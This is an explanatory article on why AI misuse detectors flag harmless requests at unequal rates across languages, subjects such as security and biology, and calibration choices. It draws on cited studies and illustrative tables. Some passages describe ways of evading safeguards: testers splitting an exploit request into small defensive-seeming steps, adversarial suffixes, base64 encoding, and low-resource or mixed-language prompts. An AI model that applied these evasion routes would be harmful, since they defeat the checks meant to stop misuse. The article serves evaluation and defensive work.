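# Unequal False-Positive Rates of AI Misuse Detectors Across Languages, Subject Domains and User Groups

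## How one threshold produces different false-positive rates

A misuse detector is a classifier that scores requests to an AI model for harmful use, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Companies run these detectors on live traffic because people can sometimes get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. When a score reaches a set threshold, the system refuses the request or sends it to a less capable model, a step called a fallback. Detectors also stop some harmless requests, which are called false positives. A detector that stops one harmless request in a hundred overall may stop one in four on some subjects, or a much larger share in one language than in another.

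### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Some detectors classify the text itself, such as guard models, which are separate language models that label text as safe or unsafe. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier trained on the activations of the model it guards, which are the numbers that model computes internally as it processes a request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds almost no computation because the guarded model computes the activations anyway. A detector's input can include more than the user's message. Anthropic tells its users in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that its classifiers also check memory, files and web search results.

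These detectors give each request a score and flag the request if its score exceeds a threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign requests that a detector flags. The catch rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful requests that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, so an operator who wants fewer false positives from the same scores generally has to let more misuse through.

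Operators usually set the threshold with a calibration set, a collection of labelled requests kept out of training. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold as a quantile. For a target FPR of 1%, it is the score that only 1% of the benign calibration requests exceed. The FPR on future requests will match the target only if those requests resemble the calibration set. When Tehabsim and colleagues used curated instructions to set thresholds for a 5% FPR, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts from real users, depending on which model it guarded.

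Research papers often report a different number, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 1 means that every harmful request scores above every benign one, and random scores would give 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how a deployed one will perform. One detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.942 on a family of attacks that add a specially built suffix to the prompt. It detected 11.4% of those attacks at a threshold with an FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at a slightly lower threshold with an FPR of 7.6%.

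### The overall rate as a weighted average

Suppose the traffic divides into groups that do not overlap, for instance by language or by subject. The group-conditional FPR is the FPR computed only on the benign requests of one group. If group 1 supplies a share w₁ of all benign requests, group 2 a share w₂, and so on, then

overall FPR = w₁ × FPR₁ + w₂ × FPR₂ + … + wₖ × FPRₖ

The overall false-positive rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of benign requests. Each group's false positives equal its number of benign requests times its rate, and the overall rate is the sum of those false positives divided by the total number of benign requests. The weights differ a little from shares of all requests if misuse is more common in some groups.

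Here is an invented service with a single global threshold, the same for everyone:

| Group | Share of benign traffic | Group FPR | Contribution to overall FPR | Share of all false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 90% | 0.2% | 0.18 points | 18% |
| Medical | 8% | 4% | 0.32 points | 32% |
| Security | 2% | 25% | 0.50 points | 50% |
| All | 100% | 1.0% | 1.00 points | 100% |

An operator who looks only at the bottom row sees that the detector correctly passes 99% of harmless requests. But it flags a quarter of the harmless security requests, which make up 2% of the traffic and produce half of all the false positives. The identity also implies that no group's rate can exceed the overall rate divided by the group's share of the traffic. If the overall FPR is 1%, a group with 2% of the traffic can have an FPR of at most 50%.

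Real deployments use much lower overall rates, but the arithmetic is the same. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's detectors for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In most of their experiments, they set the threshold so that a detector refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on production traffic. That figure includes harmful requests, but if misuse is rare, the FPR cannot be much higher. A group that makes up 0.1% of benign traffic could still have half its requests flagged without pushing the overall FPR past 0.05%. Detectors with the same overall rate can also treat the same group differently. With all detectors set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe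 flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

The data used to set a threshold can also leave out a group entirely. Kramár and colleagues chose one threshold for their probe by minimising a weighted average of errors on validation data, counting a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The validation data contained ordinary prompts and attacks but no hard negatives, which are benign requests that resemble harmful ones in wording or topic. Benign security questions therefore had no influence on the threshold. In testing, the probe flagged 6.7% of short benign security questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. The team considers occasional flags on hard negatives acceptable, so the gap is at least partly a choice.

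### Shifted scores and lost separation

Groups have different false-positive rates under one threshold because their scores are distributed differently. Suppose benign scores in most of the traffic follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. In a group whose benign scores are one unit higher, the same threshold flags 9.2%. In a group with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.5, it flags 6.0%, because more of the scores lie far from the mean.

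Stricter thresholds make the relative gap larger. At a threshold of 3.09, which flags 0.1% of the main traffic, the shifted group has an FPR of 1.8% and the more spread-out group 2.0%, roughly 18 and 20 times the main rate. A very low overall FPR therefore does not mean that the groups have similar rates.

These figures do not show whether the detector can distinguish harmful from benign requests within a group. That depends on where the harmful requests' scores lie, so the next table adds those scores. All scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the last column gives the threshold that would flag exactly 1% of each group's benign requests.

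| Group | Mean benign score | Mean harmful score | AUROC | FPR at 2.33 | Catch rate at 2.33 | Catch rate at the group's own 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main traffic | 0 | 4 | 0.998 | 1.0% | 95% | 95% |
| Shifted | 1 | 5 | 0.998 | 9.2% | 99.6% | 95% |
| Overlapping | 1 | 3 | 0.921 | 9.2% | 75% | 37% |

Measuring only false positives cannot distinguish the shifted group from the overlapping group. Every score in the shifted group is too high by one, so raising the threshold by one gives the group exactly the error rates of the main traffic. In the overlapping group, a higher threshold also brings the FPR down to 1%, but the detector then misses nearly two thirds of the misuse. A threshold that caught 95% of the misuse there would flag about 36% of the benign requests. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, and improving that trade-off requires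 a detector that better separates misuse from benign requests in that group.

Giving a group its own threshold corrects for a wider spread as well as it does for a shift, if harmful scores spread out in proportion. Real groups often combine these patterns. If benign scores rise by one and harmful scores stay at 4, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate within the group catches 75% of misuse, which is worse than in the main traffic but much better than in the overlapping group. Hard negatives probably tend to produce this pattern, because their resemblance to misuse raises benign scores without changing harmful ones.

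Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, made the same distinction for toxicity classifiers, which score online comments for abuse. They computed AUROC within a group, then computed it again using the group's harmless comments and toxic comments from outside the group. A high value within the group combined with a low value across groups suggests that the group's scores are shifted. On simple template sentences, an early version of the Perspective toxicity classifier had an AUROC of 0.98 among sentences containing the word "homosexual" and 0.43 across groups. It separated toxic from harmless sentences containing that word very well, but more often than not it scored the harmless ones above toxic sentences about other people. Earlier work had traced the problem largely to training data in which such words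 appeared disproportionately in toxic comments. A later version, trained on more balanced data, reached 0.91 across groups.

Among short real comments that mentioned homosexuality, the early version's scores for toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost entirely, so a new threshold would have helped very little.

Misuse detectors show both problems too. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a score on a model's internal attention patterns and then applied it to WildJailbreak, a set of prompts from a different source. AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850. With the old threshold, the detector had an F1 of 0.559 on the new prompts (F1 combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct). Resetting the threshold with some labelled WildJailbreak prompts raised F1 to 0.664, close to the 0.678 achieved by the best threshold in hindsight. Luo and colleagues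 also rewrote all the prompts, harmful and benign, in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. AUROC then dropped to 0.51, so the score ranked prompts barely better than chance and changing the threshold could not fix it.

Even where changing the threshold is the right remedy, it is imprecise. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes a probe trained on a clean model and then applied to a version compromised by fine-tuning. Changing only the threshold, using 100 benign prompts and a target FPR of 5%, raised accuracy for many combinations of model and layer but lowered it for some. The FPR on new benign prompts was between 4% and 9%.

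The normal curves in the table are a simplification, but some evidence suggests they are a reasonable one. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) splits AI models' errors on an image-and-text safety benchmark into a part due to the threshold and a part due to overlap. The overlap part stayed close to what two normal curves of equal width would give. The clearest example of how far groups can differ in overlap comes from a related field, the detection of AI-generated images. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), the same detection score had an AUROC of 0.980 on pictures from one image generator and 0.690 on pictures from another. At a shared threshold, fakes made up at most 2% of the accepted images for the easiest generators and 23% to 30% for the hardest.

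An operator needs both harmful and benign examples from a group to find out which problem the group has. Benign requests alone are enough to measure the group's FPR and set a new threshold, but not to estimate how much misuse that threshold will miss.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

Calculating any of these rates requires someone to decide which requests are benign. A request can be called benign because the person asking means no harm and the answer leads to none, or because the operator's policy does not prohibit it and the detector is therefore not supposed to block it. A request can meet one definition but not the other in penetration testing, where a company pays specialists to break into its own systems.

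In 2026 Anthropic published the categories used by the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5. The classifiers block prohibited uses such as ransomware, as well as "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing. Anthropic accepts that penetration testing is everyday work for security professionals, but it differs from an attack in who does it and with what authorisation, and the company wanted better ways to limit access to known good actors before allowing it. Blocking a paid penetration tester is therefore a false positive if the classifier is judged on whether the person was misusing the model, but a correct decision under Anthropic's policy. The classifiers allow low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, in many cases but still block a large fraction of it. Debugging, patching and log analysis count as benign, and Anthropic describes blocks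 there as likely false positives. The company also keeps an adjustable "safety margin", blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses less misuse.

The false-positive rate (FPR) can change severalfold depending on whether "benign" means harmless in fact or allowed by the policy. Suppose a detector flags 25 of 100 harmless security requests, including all 20 that are penetration tests the policy prohibits. The factual FPR is 25%. Under the policy meaning, only 80 requests are benign and the detector flags 5 of them, so the FPR is about 6%. A new threshold for security traffic might help with those 5, but clearing the other 20 would require a change of policy or some way for testers to prove who they are.

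The same document can use both meanings. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic applies "false positives" both to legitimate biology users whose requests the system diverts and to classifiers firing on content outside their scope. The company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. That figure measures the drop in flags and does not translate directly into an FPR of either kind, since virology and toxicology research still fell back by design. Anthropic's help page for users lists biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. That claim fits the policy meaning more easily, given how much legitimate research the policy blocks.

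Labels and counting rules add further uncertainty. An error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model, found that a notable portion of the apparent false positives arguably deserved a flag, although the benchmark's annotators had marked those prompts safe. The rule for what counts as a flag can matter even more. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gives an FPR of either 11.70% or 1.51% for a single run of one defence against prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material that a model reads), depending on the convention for turning the system's outcomes into a yes or a no. The catch rate was 94.77% under one convention and 0.80% under the other, and the system sent 68.5% of all traffic to a human reviewer.

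## Differences between languages

Developers have trained and tested most guard models mainly on English. When these models are applied to Swahili or Burmese, their scores may shift, which a separate threshold for each language can correct. The scores may also stop separating misuse from harmless requests, in which case changing the threshold doesn't help. Two papers from 2026 disagree about which of these happens, largely because they used different harmless prompts.

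### Evidence that scores shift

Language models are known to answer many harmful requests in less common languages that they would refuse in English. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text. The ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, and the six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages and 43.9% in the low-resource ones.

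A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. To tell these apart, Aziz and colleagues built a very simple activation probe. They averaged a model's activations over harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless prompts, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction v, and a prompt x with activations h(x) gets the score

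s(x) = h(x) · v

Although v was derived without data from low-resource languages, the score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

If a detector gives lower scores to Khmer text, applying the same threshold to all languages would cause it to miss misuse in Khmer without producing extra false positives there. If only the scores for harmful text fall, a new threshold for Khmer would catch just some of the missed misuse.

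The team then reset the threshold with a few labelled prompts in the target language, choosing the value that gave the highest F1. One or two harmful and one or two harmless examples were often enough to improve F1 on new prompts. A stronger version of the classifier works as follows:

1. Compute a separate harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages.
2. Describe each prompt by its position in the ten-dimensional space that these directions span.
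3. Fit a logistic regression to those positions, using the high-resource prompts plus the examples in the target language.
4. Choose a threshold and freeze it before testing.

If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, it adds v to the model's activations, which pushes the model towards refusing. Otherwise it removes v.

With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, refusals of harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The change in harmless refusals varied widely by model and language. In Sinhala, Qwen's refusals rose from 41.4% to 74.7% for harmful prompts and from 11.6% to 25.6% for harmless ones. In Yoruba, Gemma refused more harmful prompts, and its refusals of harmless ones fell from 30.4% to 25.6%. With the same examples, AdaSteer, an earlier steering method, refused 52.8% of harmless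 prompts.

These are refusal rates for a steered model, and a misuse detector that blocks whatever it flags would behave differently. The classifier marked 84.5% of harmful low-resource prompts as harmful in Qwen, 90.6% in Gemma and 67.9% in Llama. Qwen often answered these prompts even after steering, so the refusal rates understate what the classifier could catch. Choosing a threshold for the best F1 also puts no limit on the false-positive rate. With only 32 harmless examples, one false positive is a rate of about 3%, so the sample is too small to confirm that a threshold meets a 1% target, let alone 0.1%.

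An operator using Gemma may not need to collect examples in every language. Gemma's classifier had an average F1 of 0.912 when the calibration and test languages matched and 0.908 when they were two different low-resource languages. For Llama, the figures were 0.804 and 0.628. Llama also did worse than with no intervention when its classifier used only examples from high-resource languages.

The original refusal rates don't fit a simple downward shift, because refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.9% in high-resource languages to 13.5% in low-resource ones for Qwen, from 1.7% to 10.1% for Gemma, and from 0.6% to 5.9% for Llama. Aziz and colleagues describe these refusals as staying low, which is true compared with refusals of harmful prompts. A model that refuses less misuse and more harmless requests is separating the two less well, at least in its behaviour. Part of the rise may be measurement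 error, because GPT-4o-mini decided what counted as a refusal. Human annotators checked 600 low-resource responses and found that it had mislabelled about 7% of the non-refusals as refusals. That could explain much of Llama's rise, but not Qwen's 39.8% refusal rate on harmless prompts in Yoruba.

### Evidence that separation is lost

Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and their harmful ones from datasets such as AdvBench. The two kinds of prompt differ in topic and style as well as in harm, so a probe could separate them without detecting harm. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) tested whether the result holds when the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones.

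One study trained probes only on English activations, then applied them to machine translations into nine languages. In the easy condition, the probes had to separate 200 AdvBench prompts from 250 Alpaca instructions. The hard condition used XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 contrasting unsafe prompts. (The paper calls the 200 contrasting prompts safe as well, which would leave nothing to detect. This is probably a slip, since the counts match XSTest's actual labels.) Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.688 in the easy condition and 0.534 in the hard one, which confirms that the easy prompts contain clues unrelated to harm.

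The table gives their results for Qwen2.5 in six of the ten languages. The last two columns are calculated from the hard-condition AUROC, assuming that harmful and harmless scores follow normal curves of equal width.

| Language | Resource level | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard | Implied catch rate at 1% FPR | Implied FPR at 80% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 94% | 0.1% |
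| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 87% | 0.4% |
| Hindi | medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 41% | 10% |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 12% | 38% |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 11% | 39% |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 2% | 73% |

With easy prompts, Balani and Panda reproduced the near-perfect transfer. With hard ones, the probe lost much of its predictive power in Swahili and Telugu and nearly all of it in Amharic, where the 95% confidence interval of 0.496 to 0.601 includes chance. Results were similar for a second model, Aya Expanse, with scores of 0.804 in Telugu, 0.767 in Swahili and 0.547 in Amharic.

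Bad translation could produce the same pattern, so the researchers translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals using chrF, which compares short sequences of characters on a scale from 0 to 100. Languages with lower chrF tended to have larger drops in AUROC (r = −0.75), but Amharic, with by far the lowest score, accounted for most of that correlation. Without Amharic, it was −0.46 and not statistically significant. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, yet their drops were 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019. Resource level still correlated with the drop after controlling for chrF, at about 0.7 for both models.

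This control can miss important errors because a single word often decides whether an XSTest prompt is safe. A translation system might render "kill" in the Python question with a verb that applies only to living things, then translate that verb back as "kill", and chrF would show no error. An average similarity score is therefore least informative for hard negatives, where accurate translation matters most.

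Balani and Panda also looked at tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens (words or fragments of words) a model needs for each English word of the original prompt. A tokenizer built mostly for other languages cuts Telugu into very small pieces, so Qwen needs 8.2 tokens per English word in Telugu and 1.1 in Mandarin. Languages with higher fertility tended to have larger drops, with correlations of 0.59 for Qwen and 0.72 for Aya, though only the second was significant. Neither fertility nor resource level remained significant when the analysis included both along with translation quality, and nine languages are too few to separate their effects. Fertility is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Qwen splits Hindi slightly more finely than Amharic, yet the drop was only 0.069 in Hindi, compared with 0.416 in Amharic.

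Balani and Panda conclude that the model's representation of harm degrades in low-resource languages, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that a probe trained on English stops working in those languages. They never trained a probe on Amharic examples, so a different direction in the activations might still separate harmful from harmless Amharic prompts well. The harmful prompts also changed between the two conditions, from AdvBench to XSTest, so the harder harmless prompts may not account for the whole drop. They report AUROC on 450 prompts but no false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, so the last two columns of the table are only rough illustrations.

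### How both results can hold for one detector

Most harmless requests in any language are easy to recognise as harmless, such as those about recipes, homework and emails. Evidence from Aziz and colleagues suggests that an English-trained probe still works on these requests in Swahili once its threshold is adjusted. Balani and Panda's probe failed on the kind of request a Swahili-speaking nurse might send about lethal doses, or an administrator might send about how an attack works.

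An overall FPR for Swahili would barely reflect false positives in the second group. If hard negatives make up 2% of harmless Swahili requests and the detector flags 40% of them, they add only 0.8 percentage points to the Swahili rate. An operator could set a separate Swahili threshold, meet a 1% FPR target and still block two in five of these users. Calibrating by language alone is therefore not enough if separation depends on the combination of language and subject. The calibration set for each language needs hard negatives as well as ordinary traffic.

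### Measured false-positive rates of guard models

The experiments above used small probes built for research. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested guard models and commercial moderation services in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For their general test set, they took 600 English prompts from three existing benchmarks, translated them with Google's system and had fluent speakers edit the translations. The published rates imply that about 250 of the 600 prompts are harmless.

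The next table gives each detector's FPR followed by its catch rate. Tasawong and colleagues report the FPRs, and the catch rates are calculated from their FPR and F1 figures.

| Detector | English | Vietnamese | Tamil | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 9.2% / 70% | 8.0% / 63% | 45.4% / 76% | 36.3% / 65% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 12.0% / 79% | 12.4% / 74% | 11.2% / 69% | 10.8% / 57% |
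| PolyGuard-Qwen (8B) | 33.9% / 93% | 35.5% / 91% | 32.3% / 70% | 51.0% / 77% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.2% / 54% | 3.2% / 41% | 0.8% / 12% | 0.0% / 0% |

With 250 harmless prompts, a measured rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. The differences between languages for Llama Guard 3 could easily be noise, but those for Llama Guard 4 are far too large to be noise.

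Llama Guard 4 flags far too many harmless prompts in Tamil and Burmese. OpenAI's service flags too little in both languages, and in Burmese it flags nothing, harmful or harmless. PolyGuard-Qwen gets worse in Burmese, both flagging more harmless prompts and missing more harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 has almost the same false-positive rate in every language but misses 43% of harmful prompts in Burmese, compared with 21% in English, so an operator who checked only false positives would not notice the unequal protection. Llama Guard 4 is less consistent across languages than the older Llama Guard 3, so retesting each language after an upgrade seems wise.

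Whether new thresholds would fix these gaps depends on the detector. Tasawong and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. Random scores would get about 58 out of 100, because 58% of the prompts in this set are harmful. Llama Guard 4 falls from 92.6 in English to 76.2 in Tamil, so a higher threshold would reduce its false positives in Tamil but leave it well short of its English performance. Llama Guard 3 falls only from 93.9 to 90.6 in Tamil, so a new threshold could recover more of its English performance. OpenAI's service scores 58.3 in Burmese, no better than chance, so no threshold could make it useful on these prompts.

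The default thresholds are questionable even apart from differences between languages. Guard models commonly flag a prompt when the probability they assign to "unsafe" exceeds 0.5. When Tasawong and colleagues varied this threshold for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3, F1 was highest at a threshold of around 0.1.

False positives can also become common in languages with plenty of training data, but there is less direct evidence of this. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, compared several guards with models made by their own company, Exstill. Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 of 75.8 on English prompts and 56.3 across French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. The English and non-English benchmarks differ, but Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter model lost less than 2 points between them, so this difference probably does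 not explain Llama Guard 4's drop of nearly 20. The F1 scores do not show whether the additional errors are false positives or missed misuse.

### Translated and native test prompts

Awkward wording in the translations could trigger a detector, and the Tamil and Burmese figures would then exaggerate what real users experience. Tasawong and colleagues can partly check this with a second set of prompts, which native speakers wrote about topics from their own countries, in both their own language and English. This set has 420 to 480 prompts per language, about half of them safe.

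Llama Guard 4 flagged at most 1% of the safe prompts in any English version. In the local languages, it flagged 21.0% in Tamil, 18.6% in Burmese, 7.6% in Thai and 0.4% in Indonesian. Translation alone therefore does not explain why it over-flags Tamil and Burmese. OpenAI's service again caught none of the harmful Burmese prompts, although it caught about half of them in English.

False-positive rates are lower on the native prompts than on the translated set, but the difference doesn't measure how much translation inflates the rates, because the native prompts are easier. Even in English, Llama Guard 4 flagged 9.2% of the harmless prompts in the general set.

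The largest gap appeared on a third set, which contains requests to write about or encourage things that people in each country consider improper. The team produced these prompts in English, and professional translators translated them into the local languages. Llama Guard 4 flagged 11.0% of the non-harmful prompts about Singapore in English and 90.2% of the same prompts in Tamil. The non-harmful prompts include some that the team marked "sensitive" because annotators could not reach a clear majority. A detector arguably should flag those, but the labels can't account for the difference because they are the same in both languages.

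### English is not always the safest language

Detectors and models are apparently not always weakest in the languages with the least training data, so an operator cannot find their weaknesses just by ranking languages by resource level. For example, two guard models can err in opposite directions on the same Tamil prompts. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found a similar lack of uniformity in how models respond to harmful requests.

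One study gave the 315 harmful prompts of the MultiJail benchmark to 61 model configurations in ten languages and collected ten responses to each prompt. Unsafe answers were most frequent in English for 22 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all 4 of DeepSeek and 2 of Anthropic's Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Many configurations are the same model with different sampling settings, so the 22 represent far fewer separate models. On a second benchmark, 22 of 53 configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English, including 8 of OpenAI's GPT configurations.

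A model might appear safe in Bengali because it does not understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok and classed only 2.2% of responses as failures to understand. Responses in English remained 6 to 9 percentage points less safe than those in each of the low-resource languages. In a manual check of 300 examples from the configurations that were least safe in English, the English answers complied in detail, while the answers in low-resource languages were short refusals.

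They also tried to separate the reasons for unsafe answers with a statistical model borrowed from educational testing, where it relates a student's ability to the difficulty of exam questions:

P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general safety and δ is an adjustment for that model in one language. The difficulty terms are β for the prompt in English, γ for the language as a whole, and τ for any added difficulty specific to this prompt in this language. The parameter α sets how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability.

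The formula describes refusals, but its terms resemble the two problems that a detector can have. γ and δ affect all of a language's prompts together, as a shift in scores does, so a separate threshold for that language could in principle offset them. τ varies from prompt to prompt, so a single threshold per language cannot correct it. Large values of τ clustered in lower-resource languages and in categories of physical harm such as theft and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. This gives some support to Balani and Panda's view that translation is not the main cause of cross-language failures, but these prompts are openly harmful and probably easier to translate faithfully than XSTest's.

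Zhang and colleagues used only harmful prompts, so they did not measure false-positive rates in any language. A model that refuses more harmful requests in Bengali may be better at recognising them, or it may refuse more requests of every kind. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing harmless Bengali prompts.

### Dialects and mixed languages

People often write in a regional variety or an informal register, or switch languages within a sentence (code-switching). Studies of these cases have mostly measured missed misuse rather than false positives. Aziz and colleagues tested their classifier on harmful prompts that native speakers had written or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian and in Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. It missed about 5%. The harmless prompts in their accuracy tests were translations of ordinary English instructions, so they give little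 idea of how often the classifier would flag someone chatting in colloquial Indonesian. Zhang and colleagues cite 2025 work suggesting that jailbreak prompts that mix languages can weaken a model's safety behaviour, but this too concerns harmful requests.

Separate thresholds for each language are also harder to apply to text that mixes languages. A message that is half Tamil and half English belongs to neither calibration set, and language-identification software may assign it to either. Llama Guard 4's FPR on the general prompts was 9.2% in English and 45.4% in Tamil. Thresholds that equalised those rates would have to be very different, so a mixed message could pass under one and not the other.

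## Differences between subject domains such as medicine, biology and security

Misuse detectors flag harmless requests on some subjects far more often than on others, even when all the requests are in English. Medicine, biology and computer security are the main examples, because developers most want to block misuse there. Some harmless requests in these fields share only their vocabulary with harmful ones, and a detector can learn to tell the two apart. Others ask for the same thing an attacker would, and better training helps much less with those.

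### Why harmless work scores high

A detector learns whatever separates the harmful examples in its training data from the harmless ones. If the harmless examples are mostly recipes and homework, words like "pathogen" and "exploit" separate the two almost perfectly, and training does little to teach the detector a finer distinction. Adding hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, makes those words less reliable signals of harm. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes partly on harmless security prompts, such as a question about how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

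Legitimate and harmful work are harder to tell apart when they involve the same tasks. Anthropic gives two examples from biology. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from the toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In security, people have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it.

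Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes testers taking advantage of this overlap. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to try to get working exploits for known vulnerabilities out of the model. In about 74 hours and 6,500 requests, the testers never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 possible breaks. In 10 of these, they split the task into small defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. The safeguards blocked requests when the testers stated their goal. A detector that judged the small requests one at a time could have stopped them only by also blocking defenders and students who ask the same things.

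The subject of a request is also evidence about intent. Suppose 1 in 1,000 security requests is misuse, compared with 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests. If two requests are otherwise equally suspicious, the security request has about a hundred times the odds of being misuse. A detector whose scores are accurate probabilities will score it higher, so using one threshold for all subjects will tend to stop a larger share of harmless security requests than of harmless ordinary ones.

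### Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on four kinds of harmless data:

- **Ordinary short prompts** came from coding and chat traffic and from data used to train Gemini.
- **Short hard negatives** were harmless security requests that cybersecurity experts selected and labelled.
- **Multi-turn hard negatives** were synthetic conversations that resembled a gradual attack but never became malicious.
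- **Long prompts** combined ordinary coding requests with whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The harmful data included short attacks, conversations that slowly turned malicious, and long prompts with a harmful request inserted. The team also applied published jailbreaks to the short attacks and, separately, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the short attacks as stories.

They chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted average error on validation data:

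validation loss = Σ (wᵢ × errorᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

The weight w was 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives, which are harmless security requests. One percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as 10 points of missed attacks or 25 points of false positives on hard negatives. The team weighted ordinary traffic so heavily partly because attacks are very rare.

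Because the validation data contained no hard negatives, the rule reduced to

validation loss = (50 × FPR on ordinary prompts + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55

The team used the same loss to pick the best of 100 training runs for each probe design. Hard negatives therefore influenced what the probes learned, but not the choice of run.

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 for ordinary prompts, 1 for harmless security prompts and 4 for attacks. The table gives the results of the best threshold for each of three weights on hard negatives, with the other weights kept at 50 and 5.

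| Weight on hard negatives | FPR, ordinary prompts | FPR, harmless security prompts | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% | 24% |

If wrongly blocking a security engineer counted as much as wrongly blocking any other user, the engineers' false-positive rate would fall to about a fifth and the share of missed attacks would triple. Changing these weights changes how many harmless security requests the detector blocks, but it doesn't remove the inequality, because harmless security prompts still score higher than other harmless prompts.

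The next table gives the results for the probe the team selected for further experiments, a simple linear probe, and two Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers.

| Detector | FPR, ordinary short | FPR, short security | FPR, multi-turn security | FPR, long prompts | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 26.3% |
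| Linear probe with a moving average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 20.9% |

The ordinary short prompts in this test were all coding requests, so the 0.7% false-positive rate applies to harmless coding requests and might differ for general chat.

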